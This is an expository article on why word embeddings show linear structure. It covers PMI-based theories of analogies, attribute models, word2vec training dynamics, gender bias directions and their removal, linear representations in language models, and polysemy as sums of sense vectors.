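Arora, Li and colleagues tackled compression in *A Latent Variable Model Approach to PMI-based Word Embeddings* (2016), using an idealised account of how text comes about. A hidden vector, standing for the current topic, drifts slowly through a space. At each step, the chance of producing a word grows exponentially with the dot product of its vector and the topic vector. Two neighbouring words come from almost the same topic, so the chance of seeing both depends on the dot product of the topic with the sum of their vectors. If topics point in all directions equally, averaging over them leaves only the length of this sum. In the form that Lee presents, with κ and Z as constants and some small errors, the results are

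log p(w,w′) ≈ κ·‖v + v′‖² − 2 log Z

log p(w) ≈ κ·‖v‖² − log Z

where ‖v‖ is the length of v. PMI is the first quantity minus the second for each of the two words. Z cancels, and expanding the square leaves 2κ·v·v′. The PMI of two words is therefore proportional to the dot product of their short vectors, without any need for one dimension per context word.

The proof also assumes that the word vectors are isotropic, meaning that they spread out about equally in all directions. The equality of ratios behind analogies holds only roughly for each context word, but isotropy helps these errors mostly average out, because there are far more context words than dimensions. Real text doesn't satisfy this assumption. One can break a symmetric table such as the PMI table into simple patterns, called eigenvectors, each of which assigns one number to every word. An eigenvalue measures how much of the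 table its pattern accounts for. Isotropic word vectors would give equal eigenvalues, but Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* that the real ones are widely spread.

In *Skip-Gram − Zipf + Uniform = Vector Additivity* (2017), Gittens, Achlioptas and Mahoney proved that adding skip-gram vectors combines the words' meanings if all words are equally common, which is their main assumption. The sum of several words' vectors is then the vector of a word that means the same as those words together, in the sense that it predicts nearly the same neighbours. The assumption doesn't hold for real languages, where word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, with a few extremely common words and many rare ones.

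*Analogies Explained* (2019), by Allen and Hospedales, needs neither isotropic vectors nor equal frequencies. It reads the analogy as a claim that "king" and "woman" together predict the same neighbours as "queen" and "man" together. If king and woman occur independently of each other, both overall and near any given context word χ, the PMI of χ with the pair is the sum of its PMIs with the two words. Assuming the same for queen and man, equal predictions mean that

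PMI(king,χ) + PMI(woman,χ) = PMI(queen,χ) + PMI(man,χ)

for every χ, which is the parallelogram again. Where the words aren't independent or the predictions differ, the proof adds explicit error terms. This makes it more realistic than the earlier proofs but also less predictive, because it doesn't say for which relations the errors will be small.

In *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018), Ethayarajh and colleagues objected that earlier proofs made strong assumptions about either the embedding space or the distribution of words, and looked for an exact condition on the counts. Their condition uses csPMI, which is the PMI of two words plus the logarithm of how often they occur together. For the king and queen analogy to hold, king and queen must have the same csPMI as man and woman, and king and man the same as queen and woman. In the theory, csPMI determines the distance between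 two word vectors, so these equalities make opposite sides of the figure formed by the four vectors equally long. The four vectors must also lie in a plane.

The condition is attractive because we can check it by counting. But the theorem assumes that the vectors reproduce the whole table exactly, which short vectors cannot do. The theorem also implies that the analogy depends on how often king and queen occur together, and experiments on altered text cast doubt on this.

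### Two attributes and four words

Korchinski and colleagues start by representing each word as a set of yes-or-no attributes, such as male or royal, each with a value of +1 or −1. This draws on psychological studies that describe words by lists of features. Their main assumption is that each attribute influences a word's neighbours independently of the others.

A simple example has two attributes, male and royal, each assumed to be present half the time. Words that agree on an attribute occur together more often than chance, by a factor of 1 + s, and words that disagree occur together less often, by a factor of 1 − s. The strength s measures how much the attribute affects how often words occur together. Here s is 0.5 for male and 0.2 for royal. King and man agree on male but not on royal, so they occur together 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 times as often as chance predicts. King and queen agree on royal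 but not on male, so their factor is 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6.

If one word has attributes a1 and a2 and the other has b1 and b2, we can write both cases of the first factor as 1 + s1·a1·b1, since the product a1·b1 is +1 when the words agree and −1 when they disagree. The logarithm of this factor takes only two values, so it equals a constant plus γ1·a1·b1, where

γ = ½ ln[(1 + s)/(1 − s)]

This is half the difference between the two values. It gives γ1 = 0.549 for male and γ2 = 0.203 for royal. Because the logarithm turns the product of the factors into a sum, the PMI of any two words is

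−0.164 + 0.549·a1·b1 + 0.203·a2·b2

For king and queen this is −0.164 − 0.549 + 0.203 = −0.51, which is indeed ln 0.6. The constant is the same for all pairs, so we can set it aside. Two coordinates per word, √γ1·a1 and √γ2·a2, are then enough to reproduce the rest as dot products:

| Word | Male | Royal | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | +1 | +1 | (0.741, 0.450) |
| queen | −1 | +1 | (−0.741, 0.450) |
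| man | +1 | −1 | (0.741, −0.450) |
| woman | −1 | −1 | (−0.741, −0.450) |

King − man + woman is (−0.741, 0.450), which is exactly the vector for queen. The offset from man to woman equals the offset from king to queen because both change the first coordinate from 0.741 to −0.741 and leave the second unchanged. Each attribute has its own direction, and a stronger attribute has a longer offset.

Without the logarithm, the parallelogram breaks. Multiplying out the two factors gives

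1 + 0.5·a1·b1 + 0.2·a2·b2 + 0.1·(a1·a2)·(b1·b2)

The last term needs an extra coordinate, √0.1·a1·a2, which is 0.316 for king and woman and −0.316 for queen and man. King − man + woman is 0.949 in this coordinate, far from queen's −0.316, so the result is now closer to woman, at a distance of 1.10, than to queen, at 1.26.

Keeping only the largest patterns in the table would remove the product term here, because 0.1 is smaller than 0.5 and 0.2, but it doesn't work in general. If there were a third attribute with a strength of 0.05, the product of male and royal would enter the embedding before it. Korchinski and colleagues show that factorising the raw ratios gives nearly perfect analogies only when the strengths are small and almost equal and the embedding has few dimensions. With the logarithm, analogies are exact for any strengths, provided the embedding has room for all the attributes.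 They remain exact when an attribute is rarer than its opposite, because the imbalance only adds terms that each depend on a single word.

The model also suggests why short vectors are enough. Eight attributes define 256 possible words, but after taking logarithms, nine patterns account for the whole table, one for each attribute plus a constant. The number of dimensions depends on the number of attributes, not the size of the vocabulary. The ratio assumption also holds exactly in the model, because p(χ | king) / p(χ | queen) depends only on whether χ is male. These results rest mostly on the assumption that attributes are independent, which is strong but easier to interpret than the assumption that vectors are isotropic.

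### Removing the pairs from the text

Real vocabularies don't contain a word for every combination of attributes, so Korchinski and colleagues tested whether the model still works when many words are missing. They built a version with twelve attributes and kept only 15% of the 4,096 possible words, which removed more than 97% of the table. They also added noise. Analogies still worked very well once the embedding had at least twelve dimensions. Noise does harm when the embedding has too many dimensions, because the embedding then begins to include patterns that are mostly noise.

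They also tested the model's predictions on the Google analogies, using counts from Wikipedia and a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Embeddings made from logarithms did better than embeddings made from raw ratios, and their accuracy rose with the number of dimensions and then levelled off. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, they added 0.01 to every ratio before taking logarithms. Their formula for accuracy searches the whole vocabulary, with no stated exclusion of the question words, so their scores are hard to compare with other papers' scores.

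In 2020, Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos deleted from a corpus the sentences that seem most relevant to analogies, those in which both words of a pair occur together, such as king with queen. The analogies still worked. Korchinski and colleagues made a similar change to the Wikipedia counts, setting the entries for each family of pairs to zero. Accuracy fell very little, although the altered embeddings did worse when they had many dimensions.

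In the model, this happens because the direction for gender depends on the whole vocabulary. With eight attributes, the table has 65,536 cells. Removing every pair that differs only in gender changes 256 of them, and the largest effect this can have on any pattern is of the order of √256 = 16, compared with eigenvalues of the order of 256. "King" and "queen" end up on opposite sides because "king" appears near "he" and "his" and "queen" appears near "she" and "her". Deleting every sentence that mentions both "king" and "queen" doesn't change that. The csPMI condition, by contrast, depends directly on the deleted counts.

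The Wikipedia tests support the model's general predictions about logarithms, dimensions and deletions. But they don't assign attributes to real words or measure whether those attributes act independently, so they leave its central assumption largely untested.

### The order in which directions appear

None of this settles which approximation of the PMI table word2vec actually learns. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, answer the question for a close relative of word2vec. They replace the function that training minimises with a simpler approximation that is accurate when the dot products are small. They also give each word one vector instead of two, and choose weights that make every pair count equally. With these changes, they prove that training factorises a table with the entries

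2·(P(i,j) − P(i)·P(j)) / (P(i,j) + P(i)·P(j))

For pairs that occur together about as often as chance predicts, the new entry is almost the same as PMI. At 1.5 times chance, it is 0.400 and PMI is 0.405. At eight times chance, the values are 1.56 and 2.08. The two differ most for pairs that never occur together, where PMI is minus infinity but the new entry is only −2. An SVD of the PMI table wastes much of its capacity on such pairs.

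Karkada and colleagues compared several methods on two billion words of Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 and vectors of 200 numbers. Positive PMI, a common remedy, replaces negative entries with zero. The last column gives scores on MEN, a test of word similarity.

| Method | Google analogies | Word similarity |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.0% | 0.744 |
| Simplified word2vec | 65.1% | 0.755 |
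| SVD of the new table | 66.3% | 0.755 |
| SVD of positive PMI | 50.6% | 0.740 |
| SVD of PMI | 8.4% | 0.448 |

Positive PMI scores well on similarity but less well on analogies, the same pattern that Levy and Goldberg had noticed. An SVD of the new table nearly closes the gap with word2vec, even though it gives all cells equal weight. This suggests that word2vec's advantage comes more from how it treats words that rarely occur together than from the weight it gives to frequent pairs.

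Training in the simplified model starts from very small random vectors and learns the patterns in the table one at a time, beginning with the one that has the largest eigenvalue. If a pattern has eigenvalue λ and starts with a small variance ε, it emerges after a time of about

(1/λ)·ln(λ/ε)

With ε = 0.001, for example, a pattern with λ = 10 takes 0.92 units of time and one with λ = 5 takes 1.70. Each pattern grows slowly, then quickly, then levels off. It adds one dimension to the space that the word vectors occupy, so stopping early has the same effect as using vectors with fewer dimensions. In ordinary word2vec the patterns mix a little as they grow, but training proceeds in a very similar way overall.

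The earliest patterns in Wikipedia correspond to broad topics. The words closest to the first pattern are common names such as "Jones" and "David", which suggests biography. The second pattern is about government and the third is about geography. War and Britain are among the topics of the first dozen or so patterns. The hundredth has no obvious theme.

The offsets for relations such as gender and tense, which aren't themselves among these patterns, usually combine a handful of the early ones. For pairs such as "went" and "going", several of these relate to history or change over time. Karkada and colleagues stacked the offsets of about thirty pairs at a time and found that they look like random vectors with one shared direction added to each. As training adds patterns, the shared direction first becomes clearer, because the patterns that carry it are among the early ones. Later patterns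 mostly add noise, which makes the shared direction less clear again.

Another reason longer vectors can score well on analogies without having more parallel offsets is that words move further apart as the vectors gain dimensions. The sum Japan + (Paris − France) may land further from Tokyo than before and still have Tokyo as its nearest neighbour, because the other candidates have moved away too.

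The theory doesn't cover embeddings with separate word and neighbour vectors, and the researchers did not compare their results with GloVe. Their derivation showing that random starting vectors line up with the right patterns is not yet rigorous, though they believe they can make it so. The order of learning depends on the training objective as well as the text. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) analyses a simplified language model in which a suitably weighted squared error makes all the patterns grow at the same time.

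### Circles, curves and language models

In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) extend the theory from attributes with two values, such as male or plural, to properties that vary continuously, such as time of year. They observe that how often two months occur together depends mainly on the time between them, so January and March are about as closely associated as June and August. In a table of how often each pair of months occurs together, each row is therefore the previous row shifted one place, and the patterns in such a table are always sine and cosine waves.

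The slowest waves have the largest eigenvalues. The slowest sine and cosine both complete one cycle per year and have the same amplitude, so plotting the months on these two coordinates gives a circle. Faster waves add smaller variations in other dimensions. The theory predicts the amplitude of each wave from how quickly the association between months weakens as the time between them increases.

If the months are arranged in a circle, no single offset moves every month to the next. With January at (1, 0) and each month 30 degrees further round, the step from January to February is (−0.13, 0.50), and the step from July to August is the opposite, (0.13, −0.50). Moving forward by a month is a rotation, so an analogy test that added the January-to-February step to July would fail, even though the months are evenly spaced. The months lie in a plane, and no single direction in it represents the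 time of year.

Historical years form an open curve, because the last year isn't next to the first. A weighted sum of the coordinates can still estimate the year, and the estimate improves as the sum includes faster waves. For the 48 contiguous US states, a model based only on the distances between them gives patterns that vary slowly across the map, and word embeddings show similar patterns.

Karkada and colleagues removed all the counts of months occurring together from a Wikipedia table of 25,000 words and made vectors of 1,000 numbers from the rest. The months still formed a circle in the right order, though the analysis left out May, which is also a common verb. Seasonal words supply the missing information because "ski" occurs with December more than with August, and "beach" does the reverse. Adding a handful of strongly seasonal words to the months was enough to recover the order,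 but adding the number words "one" to "seventeen" was not.

The same shapes appear inside large language models, which learn from much more than pairs of neighbouring words. The researchers' predictions agreed well with these models' internal representations of months, years and states. The proofs cover only word embeddings, however, so this agreement is the only evidence for language models. One plausible explanation is that language models learn simple pairwise statistics before more complicated ones, as earlier work showed. Language models can also use context, which fixed word vectors can't. When a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the representations of the months become more circular from layer to layer.

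*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) finds that the ability to use such structure is less automatic. Small transformers trained on an artificial task first learned the facts they had seen, then learned to combine them, and solved analogies only later, after the vectors of entities in different categories had aligned. Success depended heavily on the data and on training settings such as weight decay, which keeps weights small, and larger models were not always better. The paper also reports signs of the same mechanism in pretrained language models.

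### Where the theories fall short

In the attribute model, two word pairs that differ only in the same attribute have identical offsets, so the cosine between the offsets is 1. For grammatical inflections in the Google News vectors, Fournier and colleagues found an average cosine of only about 0.3. The theories can treat the difference as noise, but that does not explain it. Much of it may be real information about particular words, such as which monarchs' names appear near "king" and "queen".

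Under the model, grammatical relations may do best because they change words' contexts more uniformly than most relations in meaning do. Plurals tend to occur near "these", "many" and "are" whatever they refer to, so being plural should change the contexts of "cat" and "treaty" in much the same way.

The weak results for lexical relations are harder to explain. "Hot" and "cold" differ in temperature, while "rich" and "poor" differ in wealth. Each pair may have its own direction, but antonymy isn't an attribute that one word in a pair has and the other lacks, so there is no obvious reason for the two offsets to be parallel. Synonyms ideally don't differ in any attribute, so their offsets have nothing to share. On this view the model predicts the weak results, but only because we decided beforehand which relations count as attributes. None of the theories gives a way to decide that from the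 text alone.

Capitals are a more serious difficulty. France and Paris appear to differ in the same way as Japan and Tokyo, so the model predicts matching offsets. But in the encyclopedic relations as a group, which include capitals, correct pairs were hardly more parallel than shuffled ones. Being a capital may affect the contexts of Paris and Tokyo differently, which would violate the independence assumption, but nobody in this line of work has measured it.

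Korchinski and colleagues acknowledge two further omissions. A word with several meanings, such as "bank", has a single row in the table, which mixes the contexts of all its meanings. Some attributes also can't vary independently because they belong to hierarchies. Being a spaniel, for example, implies being a dog. Other researchers had already found geometric structure for such hierarchies in language models, and Karkada and colleagues say their 2026 theory doesn't yet explain it.

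## Do single directions track properties such as gender or size?

An analogy compares the offsets of two word pairs. If a property such as size has its own direction, that direction should also put many words in order, with "mouse" near one end and "whale" near the other. Researchers tested this by building directions from a few pairs of opposites and comparing the resulting order of other words with human judgements.

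### Turning word pairs into a scale

Much of any single offset is specific to its word pair, so researchers usually combine several. Suppose the offset from "small" to "large" is (3, 4) and the offset from "tiny" to "huge" is (4, 3). Their average is (3.5, 3.5). Scaling that to length one gives about (0.71, 0.71).

An alternative to averaging is to take the first principal component, the direction whose squared dot products with the offsets have the largest sum. Here it is also (0.71, 0.71). Its dot product with each offset is 4.95, so the squares add up to 49. The squared lengths of the offsets add up to 50, so this direction explains 98% of the variance. Reversing the order of one pair would distort the average but not the principal component, because squaring removes the sign.

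The last step is to project other words onto the direction by taking dot products. If mouse is (1, 2), horse is (4, 2) and tiger is (2, 4), mouse scores 2.1 for size, while horse and tiger both score 4.2. A second direction for danger, say (−0.71, 0.71), gives −1.4 for horse and 1.4 for tiger, so the same word vectors can be ordered differently along different directions.

### The gender direction

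Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, looked for a gender direction in word2vec vectors trained on Google News. They took the difference between the two vectors in each of ten word pairs, including she and he, daughter and son, and Mary and John. The first principal component explained most of the variance in these ten differences, far more than any other component. With ten random vectors, each component would explain roughly a tenth of the variance.

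If every pair of the ten offsets had the same cosine c, the first component would explain (1 + 9c)/10 of the variance, so it would explain more than half only if c were above 0.44. That is higher than the average of about 0.3 that Fournier and colleagues found for inflections in the same vectors, though Bolukbasi and colleagues had picked pairs that differ in little besides gender. Even these offsets were not parallel, partly because some of the words have other uses. "Man" is also an exclamation, for example, and "grandfather" is also a verb, as in "to grandfather a regulation".

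For occupations, they projected each word onto the offset between "he" and "she" alone. "Homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" were at the "she" end, and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" were at the "he" end. Ten American crowd workers judged whether each occupation was stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral. The rank correlation between their judgements and the word2vec projections was 0.51, where 1 would mean the same order. The correlation between the word2vec projections and those from a GloVe embedding trained on web pages was higher, at 0.81.

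Counting how often two words appear together would not give this order. "Male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", probably because writers tend to mention what is unexpected, yet the vector for "nurse" is closer to "female" than to "male". The other words that appear around "nurse" must outweigh the direct pairing.

The gender direction accounts for little of a typical occupation's vector. Across 327 occupations, the average absolute cosine between the two was 0.08. A random direction in 300 dimensions would average about 0.05 if the word vectors were spread evenly in all directions, though Bolukbasi and colleagues call 0.08 substantial. A word's position relative to other words is more informative than which side of zero it falls on. For example, "male" falls on the female side, though not as far along as "female".

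### Matching a psychological test

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, adapted the Implicit Association Test to word vectors. The original test measures how quickly people respond to different combinations of words and treats faster responses as a sign of stronger association. Their version uses cosine similarities instead of response times. According to *Are We Consistently Biased?* (2019), it consists of ten tests, each with two sets of target words and two sets of attribute words.

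One of these tests uses eight female names, eight male names, eight career words such as "salary" and eight family words such as "wedding". *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) reprints the lists. For each name, we take the average cosine with the career words and subtract the average cosine with the family words. We then compare the male and female names' scores. To see whether the difference could be due to chance, we reshuffle the sixteen names into two groups of eight, which can be done in 12,870 ways, and count how often the difference is at least as large as the original one.

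This is another projection because, for vectors of length one, the difference between the two average cosines equals the dot product of the name's vector with the offset from the average family vector to the average career vector.

Caliskan and colleagues used GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion words (*Attesting Biases and Discrimination using Language Semantics*, 2019). According to *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018), their results consistently replicated the biases that the human test finds. For example, European-American names were closer to pleasant words than African-American names were. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) confirmed this with longer word lists but found no clear difference in pleasantness between male and female names.

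A difference between two groups of names is weaker evidence than an ordering, because the groups can differ even if the order within each is meaningless. Caliskan and colleagues came closer to testing an ordering with occupations, whose gender associations correlated with the gender makeup of their workforces. It is also unclear which human attitudes the score measures. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) objects that the score mixes biases people openly report with those they don't.

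### Which properties succeeded and which failed?

Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022) ran the broadest test of orderings in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*. They chose nine categories, such as animals, cities and sports, and 17 properties, such as size, danger and cost. They tested 52 combinations, because some, such as the size of sports, make no sense. Each category had 34 to 50 words. For each combination, 25 people rated every word on a sliding scale.

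The researchers built each direction from three words for each end of the scale, without using human ratings. For size, the words were "large", "big" and "huge" at one end and "small", "little" and "tiny" at the other. They used 300-dimensional GloVe vectors, averaged the nine offsets between words at opposite ends, and projected the words of the category onto the result.

The median correlation with the ratings was 0.47, which means that a typical projection accounted for about 22% of the variation in them. For a typical combination, the projection and the ratings agreed on which of two words ranked higher for 65% of word pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. In 32 of the 52 combinations, both measures were better than chance would explain. The results varied widely, as these examples show:

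| Property | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Gender | names 0.94, professions 0.92, sports 0.85, clothing 0.81, animals 0.70 |
| Danger | weather 0.79, cities 0.71, animals 0.60, professions 0.45, sports 0.38 |
| Age | names 0.62, clothing 0.56, professions 0.24 |
| Intelligence | names 0.65, cities 0.18, animals 0.08 |
| Arousal | professions 0.52, sports 0.28, cities 0.00 |
| Cost | US states 0.02, clothing −0.09, cities −0.16 |

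Projections onto the size direction also matched human ratings for animals and mythological creatures. The cost direction failed in all three categories, and so did the direction for whether a profession involves indoor or outdoor work, which had a correlation of −0.12 with the ratings. Disagreement among the raters does not explain the failures well. The average ratings from two halves of the raters had a median correlation of 0.94, and the combinations with poor projections were not simply those with inconsistent ratings. Grand and colleagues suggest that a property is harder to recover if people describe it in varied terms or seldom write about it, but they did not test this.

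The highest figure comes from a list of 20 common male names, 20 common female names and 10 unisex ones. A direction that only separates the male names from the female ones will correlate highly with the ratings, so the danger results are better evidence of a graded scale. Removing the ten words with the most extreme ratings from each successful combination reduced the median correlation from 0.61 to 0.47, so the extreme words explain only part of the effect.

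The researchers had to subtract the opposite end of the scale. When they projected words onto only one end, such as the average of "large", "big" and "huge", the median correlation was 0.06. "Large" and "small" have much in common, since both describe physical things, and subtracting one from the other removes what they share.

The nine offsets for a property do not agree closely. *Semantic projection* (Grand, Blank and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the study, reports an average cosine of 0.533 between one offset and the mean of the other eight, compared with 0.095 for offsets of different properties. Part of this agreement is automatic, because each word appears in three of the nine offsets. Six unrelated words with perpendicular vectors would give about 0.43. The correlations with human ratings are therefore much better evidence for these directions than the similarity of the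 offsets.

### Sensational analogies

The analogy in the title of Bolukbasi and colleagues' paper is the best-known evidence of gender bias in embeddings, but also some of the weakest. *Fair is Better than Sensational* (Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot, 2019) repeated the famous examples on the Google News vectors. "Man is to computer programmer as woman is to what?" gave "homemaker" under the usual rule that the answer can't repeat a question word, and "computer programmer" without it. The same question about "doctor" gave "gynecologist" with the rule and "doctor" without it.

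Linzen found that without the rule, the method usually returns one of the words in the question, whatever the subject, so this result doesn't show that the embedding is unbiased. Neither version of the question is a good measure of bias.

Starting only from "she" and "he", Bolukbasi and colleagues also searched for word pairs whose offset is parallel to the one between those two words. The two words in each pair had to be close together, because otherwise "her" would be the best partner for most words. Crowd workers judged 29 of the top 150 pairs to be stereotypes, such as "nurse" and "surgeon", and 72 to be appropriate, such as "queen" and "king".

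This avoids choosing a loaded question, but the results still depend on the settings. Nissim and colleagues tested "man is to doctor as woman is to" and got "midwife" with the original settings, a maximum distance of 1.0 and the 50,000 most frequent words. Lowering the maximum distance to 0.8 gave "doctors", and raising it to 1.2 gave "woman". Doubling the vocabulary gave "gynecologist", which the 50,000-word limit had narrowly excluded.

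Researchers also choose which analogy answers to report. Nissim and colleagues describe a paper on racial and religious bias in which the questions were accidentally reversed in the first version, yet the answers still seemed to support the hypothesis. When they tried to reproduce the result in the third version, one of the reported words ranked 7,172nd on average. They accept that embeddings contain human biases and object only to using analogies to measure them. Projections avoid the exclusion rule and give every word a score, including words that don't fit the hypothesis.

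### Removing the direction

If gender were confined to one direction, deleting that direction would remove it. Bolukbasi and colleagues tried this on all words that are not gendered by definition. They listed 218 gendered words, such as "queen" and "brother", and trained a classifier that extended the list to 6,449 of the three million words and phrases. For every other word w, with the gender direction g at length one, they computed

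w − (w·g)·g

and rescaled the result to length one. They then adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that each neutral word was equally close to both.

Afterwards, crowd workers judged 6% of the top 150 analogies to be stereotypes, down from 19%. "He is to doctor as she is to what?" now gave "physician" instead of "nurse". Scores on standard similarity and analogy tests hardly changed.

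Gonen and Goldberg then tested whether the altered vectors still contained information about gender. They took the 500 most female and 500 most male words by the original projection, leaving out words gendered by definition, and had a clustering algorithm divide them into two groups using only the altered vectors, without gender labels. The groups matched the original division for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% with the original vectors and about 50% expected by chance.

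They also trained a classifier on 1,000 words and tested it on 4,000 others. It predicted the original gender association correctly 88.9% of the time, compared with 98.3% before the removal. Part of this accuracy could come from how they defined the labels, which they based on the offset between "he" and "she". The deleted direction came from ten pairs and was slightly different. But that doesn't easily explain the clusters, which the algorithm found without any labels.

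A 2018 method by Zhao and colleagues did no better. It changed GloVe's training to put most of the gender information in the last coordinate, which users could then drop. Clustering the remaining coordinates still recovered the groups with 85.6% accuracy, and the classifier reached 96.5%.

Much of the gender association survives the removal of g because the removal barely changes how similar most words are to each other. Deleting g reduces the dot product of two words by the product of their projections onto g. For two occupations that each have a typical cosine of 0.08 with g, the reduction is only 0.0064, so most words keep almost the same neighbours. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction can measure a word's gender association but "does not determine" it.

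A small example shows how this can happen. Let the first coordinate be the gender direction and the second be some other difference that goes along with gender in the text, perhaps caring work as opposed to command:

| Word | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0.3, 0.8) | (0, 0.8) |
| receptionist | (0.4, 0.7) | (0, 0.7) |
| captain | (−0.3, −0.6) | (0, −0.6) |
| boss | (−0.2, −0.7) | (0, −0.7) |

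The first coordinate, which ordered the words by gender association, is now zero for all of them, but the second still separates the two groups. A direction can therefore track a property without containing all the information about it. In the real data, the clustering algorithm assigns each word to the nearer of two centres, so the boundary between its groups is flat and another direction largely separates them. These clusters therefore don't require a nonlinear code for gender.

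A program that sorts job applications could learn to prefer one cluster to the other without using the deleted direction. This risk remains even if the second coordinate represents caring work and gender itself has been removed. That interpretation may be right for a single pair of words, and Bolukbasi and colleagues had already warned that two words with the same bias may be similar for legitimate reasons.

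### From word vectors to language models

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, carried the idea over to models that read whole passages. Such a model turns the text so far, x, into a vector λ(x), and has a vector γ(y) for each possible next token, which is a word or part of one. As *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out, the probability of y is proportional to

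exp(λ(x)·γ(y))

A language model's next-word prediction has the same form as skip-gram's, so its coordinates, and therefore the cosines between directions, are also partly arbitrary. Park and colleagues replaced the dot product with what they call a causal inner product, which they chose so that concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, have perpendicular directions.

They also connected three meanings of "linear representation": offsets such as the one from "king" to "queen" are parallel; a linear classifier, or probe, can predict the concept from the model's activations; and adding a vector to the activations changes the concept in the output. Under the definition restated in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis*, moving λ(x) along a concept's direction must make the concept more probable in the model's predictions. Correlations with human ratings cannot show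 this effect. A successful probe also wouldn't show that the model relies on the direction the probe found, since Gonen and Goldberg's classifier succeeded even after the usual gender direction had been removed.

Evidence for such directions in language models now covers more than gender. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, cites 2023 work in which Gurnee and Tegmark found linear representations of places and dates, and Marks and Tegmark found a direction that separated true statements from false ones across several topics. It also describes a theorem that addresses the ambiguity of coordinates by showing that, under certain conditions, if one model has a given linear property, so does every other model that assigns the same probabilities to text.

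Two papers from 2025 also support only the weak version of the hypothesis. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, a survey of methods that steer models by changing their activations, acknowledges that not all representations are perfectly linear. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* notes that some features need more than one dimension.

Recent theoretical work tries to state the claim more precisely. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates the claim that a model's activations are sums of feature directions from the claim that a linear readout can recover each feature. The first can be true without the second if the directions overlap too much. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the hypothesis as a family of claims that differ in which representations they treat as the same.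 For instance, a version that treats representations as the same when they differ only by an invertible change of coordinates cannot involve angles, because such a change can alter them.

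## Can one word vector hold several meanings at once?

A tie can be a garment or a drawn match, and the verb means to fasten something. Word2vec and GloVe nevertheless give "tie" a single vector, which mixes the contexts of all three. The result might be a blur from which nobody could recover the separate meanings. But Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, argued that it is close to a weighted sum of the vectors the meanings would have had if each had its own spelling:

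tie ≈ α1·tie(garment) + α2·tie(match) + α3·tie(fasten)

The claim is hard to test on "tie" itself because the word's three meanings share one spelling, so the vectors on the right are hypothetical.

### Merging two words into one

Arora and colleagues made artificial ambiguous words by combining words they knew. They picked two words at random, w1 and the less frequent w2, and counted every occurrence of either as an occurrence of one new word, as if "banana" and "parliament" had the same spelling. They then computed a vector for the new word, keeping all other words' vectors fixed, and compared it with v1 and v2, the original vectors for w1 and w2.

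The new vector always lay close to the plane of v1 and v2. Its cosine with the plane averaged 0.97, compared with about 0.07 for a random vector in 300 dimensions. So the new vector was approximately α·v1 + β·v2. The weight α of the more frequent word stayed near 1, while the weight β of the rarer word fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the frequency ratio, with considerable scatter (the correlation was −0.67).

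Two random words seldom share contexts, but the meanings of one word often do. For example, "knot" can appear near "tie" in both its garment and verb senses. The experiment is therefore better evidence for unrelated meanings, such as the bank of a river and a bank that lends money, than for related ones. It is also simpler than ordinary training, in which the vectors for "trousers" and "equaliser" would change at the same time as the vector for "tie".

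### Why rare meanings don't vanish

A rare meaning contributes more to a word's vector than its share of the word's occurrences. If the vector were a plain average over those occurrences, a meaning that accounts for 1% of them would contribute only 1% of the vector. In 2016, Arora and colleagues attributed the larger contribution to the logarithm in PMI.

Let r be the frequency of w2 divided by the frequency of w1, and suppose that no context word occurs with both. Take a context word χ that occurs only with w2. Merging the words doesn't change how often χ appears beside them, but the merged word is 1 + 1/r times as frequent as w2 was. Its PMI with χ is therefore

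PMI(χ, w2) − log(1 + 1/r)

For a context word that occurs only with w1, the amount subtracted is log(1 + r), which is close to zero when w2 is rare.

Suppose w1 is 100 times as frequent as w2, and "equaliser" appears near w2 400 times as often as chance predicts. After the merger, it appears near the new word only about 4 times as often as chance predicts, a fall of 99%. But its PMI falls by only 77%, from 5.99 to 1.38. For weaker associations, PMI falls by a larger percentage. A context word that appeared near w2 20 times as often as chance predicts would appear near the merged word less often than chance predicts, so its PMI would be negative.

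Training fits dot products to these PMIs. If v1 and v2 are perpendicular, along with some further assumptions about the vectors of context words, the weights come out as roughly

α = 1 − c1·log(1 + r) and β = 1 − c2·log(1 + 1/r)

where c1 and c2 are small constants that depend on the words. With both set to 0.1 for illustration, β is 0.93 when the words are equally frequent, 0.76 when w2 is a tenth as frequent as w1, and 0.54 when it is a hundredth as frequent.

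A later version of the theory gives rare meanings less weight. The 2018 revision of *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* uses a variant of the random-walk model of text, and its theorem weights each meaning by its share of the word's occurrences, so a meaning that accounts for 1% of occurrences would have almost no weight.

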